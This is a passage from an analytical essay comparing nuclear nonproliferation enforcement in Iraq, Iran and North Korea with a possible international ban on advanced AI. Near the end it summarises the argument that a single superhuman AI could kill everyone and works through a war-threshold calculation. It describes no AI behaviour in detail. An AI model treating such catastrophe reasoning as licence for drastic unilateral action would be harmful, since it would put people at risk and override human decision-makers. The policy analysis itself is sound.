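American officials had argued that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges. ElBaradei reported that the tubes were probably for rockets, as Iraq claimed, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have been able to redesign them for enrichment. None of the magnets Iraq had declared would work directly in a centrifuge. He also reported that documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were "not authentic". After three months the inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived a nuclear weapons programme.

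ElBaradei did not claim certainty. He said that Iraq probably had the expertise to make suitable magnets, and he wanted monitoring to continue. According to the United Nations, Blix told the Council at the same meeting that the remaining disarmament work would take months, rather than weeks or years.

Ten days later ElBaradei announced that the United States had advised him to take his inspectors out of Baghdad. The invasion began on 20 March.

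The Iraq Survey Group later confirmed his main finding. It concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed since then. It found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. Aggressive inspections had forced Saddam to admit to the programme and to destroy or surrender parts of it. He had wanted to preserve his scientists' knowledge, and several senior officials assumed that he would restart the programme once sanctions ended. The group relied partly on prisoners who might have lied to avoid prosecution, but its physical searches also failed to find a programme.

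### The occupation

In May 2003 Paul Bremer, an American diplomat, took charge of Iraq as head of the Coalition Provisional Authority. The Authority's first regulation gave it "all executive, legislative and judicial authority necessary to achieve its objectives". Later that month the Security Council, which had not authorised the invasion, recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and lifted the trade sanctions.

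Bremer's first order removed senior members of Saddam's Ba'ath Party from public jobs. It affected an estimated 20,000 to 100,000 people, including teachers and hospital managers. His second order dissolved the army and other security bodies, which put several hundred thousand armed or trained men out of work. Many officers later joined the insurgency.

Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation, rewrote much of Iraq's economic law. He let foreigners own Iraqi companies outright, except in oil and some other sectors, and take all the profits abroad. He suspended import duties and capped the top rate of income tax at 15%. International law requires an occupying power to respect the existing laws unless it is absolutely prevented from doing so. In March 2003 Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, had warned Tony Blair that major economic reforms would need further authority from the Security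 Council.

The occupation fails badly on the five questions that separate a strict prohibition from a tyrannical one. It covered almost every kind of conduct, from paying taxes to publishing newspapers, and Bremer closed one newspaper for 60 days in March 2004. Its soldiers acted directly on Iraqis. Bremer could veto decisions of the Iraqi council he had appointed. He answered to Washington, and one of his orders protected coalition personnel from Iraqi courts. He signed about a hundred orders and could enlarge his powers by signing another.

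Iraqis' one effective means of refusal was to protest in large numbers. The senior Shia cleric Ali al-Sistani ruled that only elected Iraqis could write a constitution, and Bremer had to abandon his plan for an appointed body. The authority lasted little more than a year and handed power to an Iraqi government on 28 June 2004. The dictatorship it replaced was much more brutal and had no end date. But Iraqis had no lawful way to hold Bremer to account while he ruled them.

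The occupying powers also sidelined the nonproliferation inspectors. ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA was the only organisation with legal power to verify Iraq's nuclear disarmament and asked for it to return (UN News, *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*). The Americans let a small team visit Tuwaitha in June 2003 to account for uranium after the site was looted, but they gave the weapons search to their own Iraq Survey Group. In October 2004 the IAEA reported the loss of about 340 tonnes of high explosives from Al Qa Qaa, where its inspectors had kept the most sensitive stocks under seal before the war.

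### Did the ban restrain the war or supply its pretext?

Defenders of the regime can point out that its institutions opposed the war. The IAEA publicly contradicted the nuclear case for it. At the vote on Resolution 1441, France said that the wording no longer allowed automatic use of force, and Russia and China stressed that only the inspectors could report violations. The United States, Britain and Spain proposed another resolution to clear the way for war, but withdrew it when they could not get the votes. In 2004 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, called the invasion illegal. On this account, the war happened because two powerful governments went outside the regime's procedures, so the occupation is not evidence of what those procedures lead to.

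Critics answer that the ban gave the United States and Britain their case for invading. The threat of banned weapons was the main reason the two governments gave, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004) notes. Their legal argument also came from the disarmament resolutions. The Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990, and Resolution 687 had suspended that authority on condition that Iraq disarmed. They argued that the authority revived once the Council declared Iraq in "material breach". At the November vote the American representative said that nothing in Resolution 1441 stopped any country from acting to enforce UN resolutions. The text was a compromise reached after weeks of bargaining, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, so each government could read its own position into it.

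Iraq also had to prove that it no longer had weapons it had once hidden, but it had destroyed many of them in secret in 1991 and kept poor evidence of their destruction. Every gap in its accounts looked like a sign of a hidden stockpile, especially during the four years without inspectors. When a ban requires an accused state to prove its innocence, an innocent state will sometimes look guilty.

The governments' motives remain in dispute. Bush said that the intelligence had been wrong but that Saddam had still been "a real risk" after 11 September. Democrats replied that Iraq had been a diminishing threat, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*. American intelligence agencies had concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had resumed its nuclear programme, and some governments that opposed the war also suspected Iraq of having chemical weapons. In 2008 the Senate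 Intelligence Committee reported that the administration had presented as fact some claims that the intelligence did not support, though most of the committee's Republicans rejected its conclusions.

Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defense secretary, said in a 2003 interview that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the reason for war because everyone in the government could agree on it. He said they had also been concerned about terrorism and Saddam's treatment of his people. Some writers emphasise oil, the hope of spreading democracy, or a wish to show American strength. Evidence of other motives does not prove that the fear of weapons was insincere, because officials can believe in a threat and also find it convenient.

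The ban probably mattered more to Britain's decision than to America's. Goldsmith had advised that changing a foreign government was not a lawful reason for war, so Blair needed the disarmament resolutions. The Bush administration claimed a right to act without the Council, and might well have invaded on other grounds. The inspectors exposed bad evidence, but the Council could not stop the United States, and its earlier decisions had given the invasion the appearance of legal authority.

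### Why Iraq remained the exception

The Council never gave inspectors the same powers in any other country. Iraq's position in 1991 was unusual because it had invaded a neighbour, lost a war the Council had authorised and accepted disarmament as a condition of the ceasefire. The permanent members also agreed about Iraq then. By December 1999 they no longer did, and Russia, China and France abstained when the Council created UNMOVIC.

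North Korea was a more advanced violator, but it had China as a neighbour and protector, and its artillery could reach Seoul. Libya gave up its equipment in 2003 by agreement with the United States and Britain, so nobody had to force inspections on it. The IAEA sought wider access to other states through the voluntary Additional Protocol.

The occupation also discouraged similar interventions. It led to years of fighting that killed more than 100,000 Iraqis and about 4,500 American troops, and its main justification turned out to be false. Governments that proposed tough action against other suspected violators now had to answer comparisons with Iraq.

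The special powers over Iraq also ended. In June 2007, the Council ended the mandates it had given UNMOVIC and the IAEA in Iraq. In December 2010, after Iraq had signed the Additional Protocol, the Council lifted the remaining restrictions on its civilian nuclear work, nineteen years after imposing them.

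## Iran, 2002 to 2026

Iran's dispute with the IAEA began in 2002, a few months before UN inspectors returned to Baghdad. Iran later accepted the most intrusive inspections any state had agreed to by negotiation. It has since suffered two bombing campaigns and the killing of its leader, and inspectors now see very little of its nuclear programme. Iran is the strongest case for the worry that enforcement is becoming more violent as inspection weakens.

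### Hidden plants and sanctions

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz and a secret heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran needed heavy water for a type of reactor well suited to producing plutonium. It replied that its safeguards agreement required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors soon learned that Iran had also imported uranium and tested centrifuges without telling them.

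Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003 after talks with Britain, France and Germany, and began applying the Additional Protocol without ratifying it. In February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Iran then stopped applying the Protocol and started enriching again.

The Security Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010 ordering Iran to stop enriching uranium. Four of them imposed sanctions, mostly on nuclear and missile goods, arms and named officials. American and European sanctions hurt ordinary Iranians much more. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by about half, and imported medicines became scarce and expensive.

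Some governments also used sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at Natanz. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists. No international body approved these operations, and no government was held accountable for them.

### The agreement of 2015

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. For ten years it would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old type. In return, the other parties would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

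Ordinary safeguards leave out the early stages of uranium processing, but the JCPOA let the IAEA monitor all of Iran's production of uranium concentrate for 25 years and its manufacture of centrifuge rotors for 20. Inspectors could visit Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow every day, and instruments there measured enrichment continuously. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to give up some weapons research that needs no nuclear material, such as computer simulations of a nuclear explosion.

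The agreement also set a deadline for disputes over undeclared sites. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a request for access. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide, and Iran had three days to comply:

14 + 7 + 3 = 24 days

Five votes were enough and no party had a veto, so the United States, the three European countries and the EU could together overrule Iran, Russia and China.

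Opponents of the deal said that 24 days would let Iran clean up a site. Its defenders replied that uranium leaves traces for years. In 2019, inspectors took samples at a warehouse that Israel had publicly identified in Tehran's Turquzabad district. Iran had already cleared the building, but the samples still contained uranium particles. The defenders were right about nuclear material, but computer files and tests with ordinary explosives leave no uranium behind.

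Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, linked some of the relief to inspection. In the text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Security Council asked the IAEA to report as soon as the agency could conclude that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. An early conclusion would have ended several restrictions sooner.

Many opponents also disliked how little the agreement covered. It left out Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups abroad and its treatment of its own people, and the agreement's main limits would expire. Those omissions made the deal a good example of a limited mandate. They also probably made it possible, because Iran would hardly have accepted such inspections along with demands on those other issues.

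### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and brought back American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Two weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands that widened the aim of the sanctions to Iran's whole foreign policy. Most had nothing to do with nuclear work. They included leaving Syria, ending arms supplies to the Houthis in Yemen and releasing detained foreigners.

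By leaving, the United States also gave up its seat on the commission that could require Iran to open a suspicious site, and the remaining Western members no longer had the five votes needed to do so. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. In November 2020 assassins used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's earlier weapons programme. Iran's parliament responded with a law that cut back inspections, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In June 2022 it removed the cameras installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it could never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

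Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of this material, enough for about ten bombs. The EU told the Board that Iran was the only non-nuclear-weapon member of the NPT to have made so much highly enriched uranium, and that it had no credible civilian reason to do so. American policy helps explain why Iran abandoned the limits, but not what civilian use the material would have.

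### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Iran, which had recently told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, condemned the finding. Israel began bombing the next day. The IAEA cancelled its first visit to the new plant and later withdrew all its inspectors from Iran. On 22 June the United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and the fighting stopped on 24 June.

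Both governments claimed to be acting in self-defence, and neither had the Security Council's authorization. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though she called its stock of enriched uranium unprecedented for a country without one. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. So the attackers acted on what Iran might do with its uranium, and they thought waiting for proof would be too dangerous.

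Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, then negotiated new inspection procedures and signed them in Cairo on 9 September. By then the European parties had already started the process of restoring UN sanctions.

### The disputed return of UN sanctions

The right to restore the old sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, readmitted inspectors and accounted for its uranium. They judged Iran's response inadequate and started the 30-day process on 28 August. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes, and the six resolutions came back into force on 28 September.

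Iran, Russia and China argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain because they had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits after 2018 and had skipped the agreement's dispute procedure. When the United States tried to restore UN sanctions in 2020 through the same process the Europeans later used, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it had already left the agreement. Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim because they had never left. But the outcome looked one-sided, because Iran was penalized for its breaches while the United States, which broke the agreement first, was not.

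The IAEA now treats the old resolutions as binding, while Russia and China do not. In November 2025 the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's compliance with them. Radio Farda reported the vote as 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions. Iran cancelled the Cairo procedures the same day.

### The war that began in February 2026

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, to advise on inspections. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Israeli air strikes that day killed Ali Khamenei, who had been Supreme Leader since 1989. His son Mojtaba succeeded him.

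Iran attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for oil from the Persian Gulf, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Counts of the dead in Iran range from about 3,400 (the UN's humanitarian office) to 7,650 (the Kurdish rights group Hengaw).

In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). By 11 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026).

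The Board's September resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council received four more votes than its resolution of the previous November. The same 35 countries sat on the Board for both votes, so support for action against Iran had grown even though two of Iran's critics were bombing it.

The war was still unresolved in early December. On the 1st, Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement. On the 4th, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 280*, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's security council, refused to reopen the strait until Washington met seven conditions, while President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was ready for dialogue. The same day, Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that the American blockade had turned back 163 ships.

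### What inspectors can and cannot see

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran and one smaller location. Seven facilities held nuclear material and were damaged in June 2025. Thirteen were undamaged, including three units at the Bushehr nuclear power station. Between the start of the 2026 war and November, inspectors visited only Bushehr, in June and September. Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to about 4.5%, so inspectors can learn little there about a possible bomb.

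Inspectors have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan and do not know exactly where it is. They also cannot confirm the amount or location of Iran's enriched uranium, which totalled 9,874.9 kg across all enrichment levels before the first attack. Iran has kept them out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they do not know how many centrifuges survive.

Satellites show only the outside of these places. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but it could not tell what the vehicles carried. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). This is reassuring about large buildings but provides little evidence about whether Iran has a small hidden workshop.

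In its report of 13 November, the IAEA concluded that it could not rule out diversion of Iran's declared material. It urged Iran to accept "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The bombing damaged the known plants, but it also left the world less sure where the most dangerous material was.

### Did the attacks end Iran's duty to admit inspectors?

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November, its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Later that month, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The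 Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

Iran has some legal support. The IAEA's General Conference resolved in 1985 and 1990 that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the UN Charter and the Agency's own Statute. Director General Rafael Grossi repeated this to the Board of Governors on the first day of the 2025 strikes. Member states that want Iran to obey the Board's resolutions have not enforced the General Conference's resolutions against Israel or the United States.

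Iran also has a security reason for refusing inspectors access. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the IAEA probably wanted access so it could judge how well American weapons had worked. That suspicion may be unfair to the inspectors, but the Board's resolution of November 2025 asked Grossi to report the locations of Iran's uranium, and the United States sits on the Board. A government that expects more air strikes has good reason to withhold that information.

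The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances. In a joint statement published by the UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they accept that safety concerns have affected inspections but cite the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out. They add that the restored UN resolutions require Iran to halt enrichment under IAEA supervision. In June 2026 the IAEA's Board also declared that Iran could not amend or suspend its agreement on its own.

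The Western governments have the better case on the text. Iran made its agreement with the IAEA, which did not attack Iran. The agreement covers unusual incidents and requires a report "without delay" when nuclear material may have been lost. A state that can no longer accept inspection can leave the NPT. Iran has not left, although its parliament is ready to pass the necessary law as soon as the leadership decides to, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

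Iran's foreign ministry also blames the attacks for the alleged non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). But the Board made its finding the day before the first strike. The attacks better explain the later loss of access. Danger cannot be the only reason for that loss, though, because Iran has admitted inspectors to Bushehr, whose grounds were hit in 2026, and kept them out of research reactors that the IAEA lists as undamaged in 2025.

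However, the legal answer does not get inspectors into the tunnels. Grossi has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, and a private arrangement that kept locations from the Board might satisfy both sides better than another resolution. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board's November meeting.

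### Nuclear sites or the government?

The Trump administration presented the June 2025 strikes as an attack on nuclear facilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the mission was not about regime change. Trump wrote on social media the same day that if Iran's rulers could not make the country great again, there might as well be a regime change. Israel had also killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu thought the war might bring down Iran's government.

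Trump and Netanyahu were much less ambiguous about regime change in February 2026, when they called on Iranians to take over their government once the bombing had weakened it. Their other stated reasons for the war included Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles, its allied militias and its killing of protesters in January. The Trump administration also spoke of Iran's oil and gas. The IAEA's June report recorded new war damage at only three sites, which is few for a campaign supposedly aimed at nuclear facilities. They were Natanz, a heavy-water plant and a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. By December Trump was saying that he was not actively seeking a change of leadership but would not object to one, according to India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran*.

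The claim that the nonproliferation regime never sought general political control is false if the regime includes the pressure that governments apply in its name. The two attacking governments tried to influence who rules Iran, which is not a nuclear question, by killing its leader. Iranians could not vote against those governments or appeal to any court they would obey, and one of the two, Israel, is not a member of the NPT.

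In defense of the nonproliferation regime, the war probably had other causes, including decades of American and Israeli hostility to the Islamic Republic. But most enforcers have other motives, and a ban that gives a hostile government a respectable reason for war is more dangerous than its written rules suggest. The prohibition at least helped the attackers, because other governments could accept fear of an Iranian bomb as a reason for war.

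It remains true that the IAEA never asked Iran to change its rulers. It asked for access to nuclear sites and supported negotiation. The two governments that did want new rulers have not installed any. Iran still has its own president, parliament and Supreme Leader, whereas an American administrator governed Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

### Who authorised force, and what happened to inspection

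| Attack | Authority | Inspection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | None; the Security Council condemned it | Routine visits went on while Iraq built a secret programme |
| Coalition on Iraq, 1991 | Security Council, to free Kuwait | Iraq had to accept much wider inspection |
| United States and Britain on Iraq, 1998 | Disputed; they relied on earlier resolutions | No UN weapons inspectors for almost four years |
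| United States and Britain on Iraq, 2003 | Disputed; they relied on earlier resolutions | The occupiers ran their own search |
| Israel on a suspected Syrian reactor, 2007 | None | Syria allowed one visit to the site, then refused more for years |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | None; they claimed self-defence | Iran closed the bombed sites |
| United States and Israel on Iran, 2026 | None; they claimed self-defence | Inspectors saw only Bushehr |

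Among the seven cases, inspection became stronger only after the 1991 Iraq war, which the Council had authorised. Seven cases are too few to prove that authorisation made the difference, and Iraq had also lost a ground war. But authorisation plausibly helped, because the Council could offer Iraq a ceasefire on condition that it admitted inspectors, and the powers that had defeated Iraq backed the offer. Neither the IAEA nor the Council can promise Iran safety if it opens its tunnels, because Washington and Jerusalem decide whether to bomb again.

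Inspections in Iran were strongest in the two years after January 2016, when the other parties to the nuclear deal had lifted most nuclear sanctions and no country was bombing Iran. Later attacks and sanctions often led Iran to remove cameras or close sites, and the loss of information gave its enemies more reason to fear that it was seeking a weapon. Iran's concealment came before this cycle, since it was already hiding Natanz in 2002. In most other countries, the IAEA's work has continued much as before.

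## A ban that could survive failures

A fourth explanation for the nonproliferation regime's mildness is that it did not have to succeed every time. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after the NPT came into force in 1970, and the regime carried on. Governments punished some of them but did not respond by searching every country's laboratories or setting up a world authority. If the regime's enforcers could live with a few failures, they had less reason to take extreme measures to prevent each one.

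### The forecasts and the result

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk for a philanthropic organisation, explains in Asterisk magazine that Kennedy was relying on a secret study he had received a month earlier. It listed eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. It forecast that many more would follow as the cost fell.

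Four of the eight built nuclear weapons, though only China and Israel did so by 1973. The study missed Pakistan and North Korea. Its estimates of who could build a bomb were fairly good, but no large group of later nuclear states emerged. Many forecasters had assumed that any country able to build the bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation.

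After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow. Only three have done so since, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its six weapons in 1989. About 30 states have started nuclear weapons programmes and ten have succeeded (Miller and Narang, 2018, *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*).

### How North Korea got the bomb

North Korea asked the Soviet Union and China for help with a bomb in the early 1960s. Both refused, though Moscow trained North Korean scientists for civilian work. By the end of the 1970s Kim Il Sung had decided to go ahead alone. He ordered a reactor at Yongbyon that could make plutonium from natural uranium and did not need heavy water, so North Korea could build and run it with little foreign help.

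North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure and in return for a promise of power stations, but did not admit inspectors under the treaty until 1992. It told them that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had about 90 grams. The inspectors dated samples from the equipment, which was possible because one form of plutonium slowly decays into americium. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) reports that the samples showed three rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that North Korea had 7 to 14 kg of plutonium, or roughly one or two significant quantities.

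Inspecting two waste stores would probably have settled the question. According to the United Nations, North Korea refused to open them, saying they were military buildings. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused that too. On 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April. On 11 May the Security Council called on it to comply but imposed no penalty, because China opposed sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

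The crisis returned in 1994, when North Korea began unloading fuel from the reactor. Hans Blix, head of the IAEA, said his agency had permanently lost the ability to check whether any fuel had gone into weapons. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and worked out the basis of a deal. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for American promises of oil, help with two power reactors and better relations.

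The freeze lasted eight years. The United States was late with much of what it had promised, and North Korea secretly bought enrichment technology from A. Q. Khan's network. The deal collapsed after Washington confronted North Korea about the enrichment in October 2002. In January 2003 North Korea left the NPT, arguing that it had already served its notice in 1993.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than one kiloton and probably went wrong. Its sixth, in 2017, had a yield well over 100 kilotons. The Security Council imposed no nuclear sanctions until after the first test, and China's trade with North Korea grew sharply over the next eight years.

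On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of eight experts that had reported on breaches of the sanctions since 2009. Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press that Western governments accused Russia of shielding its purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). The sanctions remain in force, and the United States said it would find another way to monitor them, according to the Arms Control Association.

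Peh and Park think the regime did its job up to 2003, because the IAEA exposed the cheating and gave governments a legal basis to act. They call full compliance an unrealistic benchmark for any international institution. Their judgment is fair to the inspectors, who found the cheating within months of arriving. But governments then knew for fourteen years that North Korea had lied, and they did not prevent its first test. A ban that could not survive a single violation would have to achieve full compliance.

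### Why nobody invaded

When South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, learned of the American plan to bomb Yongbyon in June 1994, he summoned the US ambassador and then appealed to President Bill Clinton. He said a war would kill countless people and ruin his country's economy. His two successors also ruled out force, and one of them, Roh Moo-hyun, later wrote that he had talked the Americans out of surgical strikes. North Korean artillery and short-range missiles can reach nearly all of South Korea. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that the decisive reason North Korea succeeded in getting the bomb was that South Korean leaders refused to accept the losses a war would bring. According to a leaked document, Kim Young-sam told an American diplomat fourteen years after the crisis that a strike would have left everyone better off.

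Miller and Narang doubt that the danger to South Korea is the whole explanation, since Iraq and Iran could also hit American allies. They give more weight to China, which feared that a North Korean collapse would bring refugees and American troops to its border. By 2002 the Americans also feared that North Korea already had enough plutonium for several bombs.

Israel made the opposite choice when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria and later attacked Iran. Its leaders have treated a nuclear-armed enemy in the region as a threat to the country's existence, a conviction that a 38 North article traces to the Holocaust and the Hamas attacks of October 2023. The government went ahead with its 2025 campaign against Iran even though its planners expected heavy civilian casualties. The article credits this resolve with stopping three nuclear programmes, but this overstates its effect in Iraq, which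 began secret enrichment the year after the Israeli raid and gave up only after losing the 1991 war.

The contrast between the two countries supports the fourth explanation, though. Enforcers used the most violence where they believed they could not tolerate failure, as Israel believed about Iran and the Bush administration said about Iraq after 11 September. In Korea, governments that badly wanted to stop North Korea from getting the bomb decided a war would be worse. Iraq and Iran also had no protector as committed as China was to North Korea, so the enforcers' beliefs were not the only difference.

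### What made failure bearable

North Korea's bomb protects it from invasion but has not let it conquer anyone, because the United States also has nuclear weapons. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, could destroy much of Seoul, but he would expect the Americans to destroy his government in return. A country that gets the bomb when others already have it gains security and some prestige, but little power to command other countries.

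American protection also meant that South Korea and Japan did not need to build nuclear weapons in response to North Korea's. According to Robichaud, the United States renewed its promises to defend its allies after India's test, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own alliance.

American officials had feared since the 1960s that each new nuclear power would cause several more. In a review in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Andrew Coe doubts that the effect was so strong. Six countries besides the United States had the bomb by the mid-1970s, but the United States still managed to stop most others from getting it, so one failure did not make the next inevitable.

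Most governments also decided they did not want the bomb. Sweden, Canada and Australia considered it and gave up the idea, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of the region. A bomb has almost no commercial use, and a country can have nuclear electricity without one. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes attract inspectors and give a government more to lose from sanctions.

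Governments chose to live with these failures, and the failures were bearable only in that sense. If a North Korean weapon ever destroys a city, Kim Young-sam will look right to have regretted his decision.

### How much the regime achieved

If most countries never wanted the bomb, the regime may deserve little credit for how few have it. But Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions achieved more than they appear to have done. He found that since the late 1970s they had failed to halt weapons programmes already under way but had deterred countries from starting them. By then, Congress had passed laws that made the threat believable. Governments that depended on American trade or protection could see what they would lose by seeking a bomb and did not begin. The governments that went ahead were isolated ones with less to lose, so sanctions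 against them usually failed.

Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, counts 22 cases of sanctions against programmes that had already started. Sanctions worked in three, or 14%. Matthew Fuhrmann, another of the reviewers in the discussion by Saunders and colleagues, compares judging sanctions by this rate to judging a speed limit by the number of fines, which leaves out the drivers who slowed down to avoid one.

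The reviewers mostly accepted Miller's argument but thought it hard to separate the effect of American sanctions from that of other changes, such as the tighter controls that exporting countries placed on nuclear trade in the same years. Fuhrmann suspected that Miller might have attributed some of the NPT's effect to sanctions, although Miller's statistics had tried to account for treaty membership. Coe thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union. If Washington had let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would have armed its own friends, so both superpowers gained by stopping everybody.

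Robichaud suspects that the widespread belief that countries should not acquire nuclear weapons mattered more than sanctions or alliances. The scholars disagree about how much each factor contributed, but their evidence suggests that pressure works best on governments that have a lot to lose and only moderately want the bomb, and that it rarely stops determined ones. Such a regime can keep the number of nuclear powers low, but it cannot guarantee that the number will not rise.

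### When one violation could be fatal

Some supporters of an AI ban think that keeping the number of violators low would not be enough. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that if one company built an AI far beyond human ability, people in every country would die, including those in countries that had kept the ban. Nuclear deterrence would be little help against a builder already willing to risk everyone's life, including their own.

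Rough numbers show how this could change an enforcer's reasoning. Suppose a government suspects another country of breaking a ban and wants only to minimise deaths. It should attack if:

chance of catastrophe × deaths in the catastrophe > deaths in the war

Suppose the war would kill a million people and would certainly remove the danger. If the danger is a nuclear attack that would kill five million, the government should attack only if the chance of it is above one in five. If the danger is the death of all eight billion people on Earth, the threshold becomes:

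1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 8,000

At that level, almost any unexplained building would justify a war. Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" argument in the hydrogen bomb case worked the same way, though he was deciding only whether to block a magazine article.

Governments do not really decide by this formula. An attack might fail, drive the work underground, or break up the coalition that supported the ban. The threshold also depends on which country would be attacked. If a war with a nuclear-armed country would kill two billion people, the threshold rises to one in four. Weak countries could therefore face attack on slight suspicion, while the United States, China and Russia would be fairly safe until the evidence was strong. India's complaint about nuclear apartheid would apply much more strongly.

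A government can bomb a data centre without governing the country around it. But a government that might go to war over a one-in-8,000 suspicion has a strong reason to demand more inspection first, and it would be hard to say how much would be enough. In this way, a ban limited to one technology might grow into wider control.

### Zero against few

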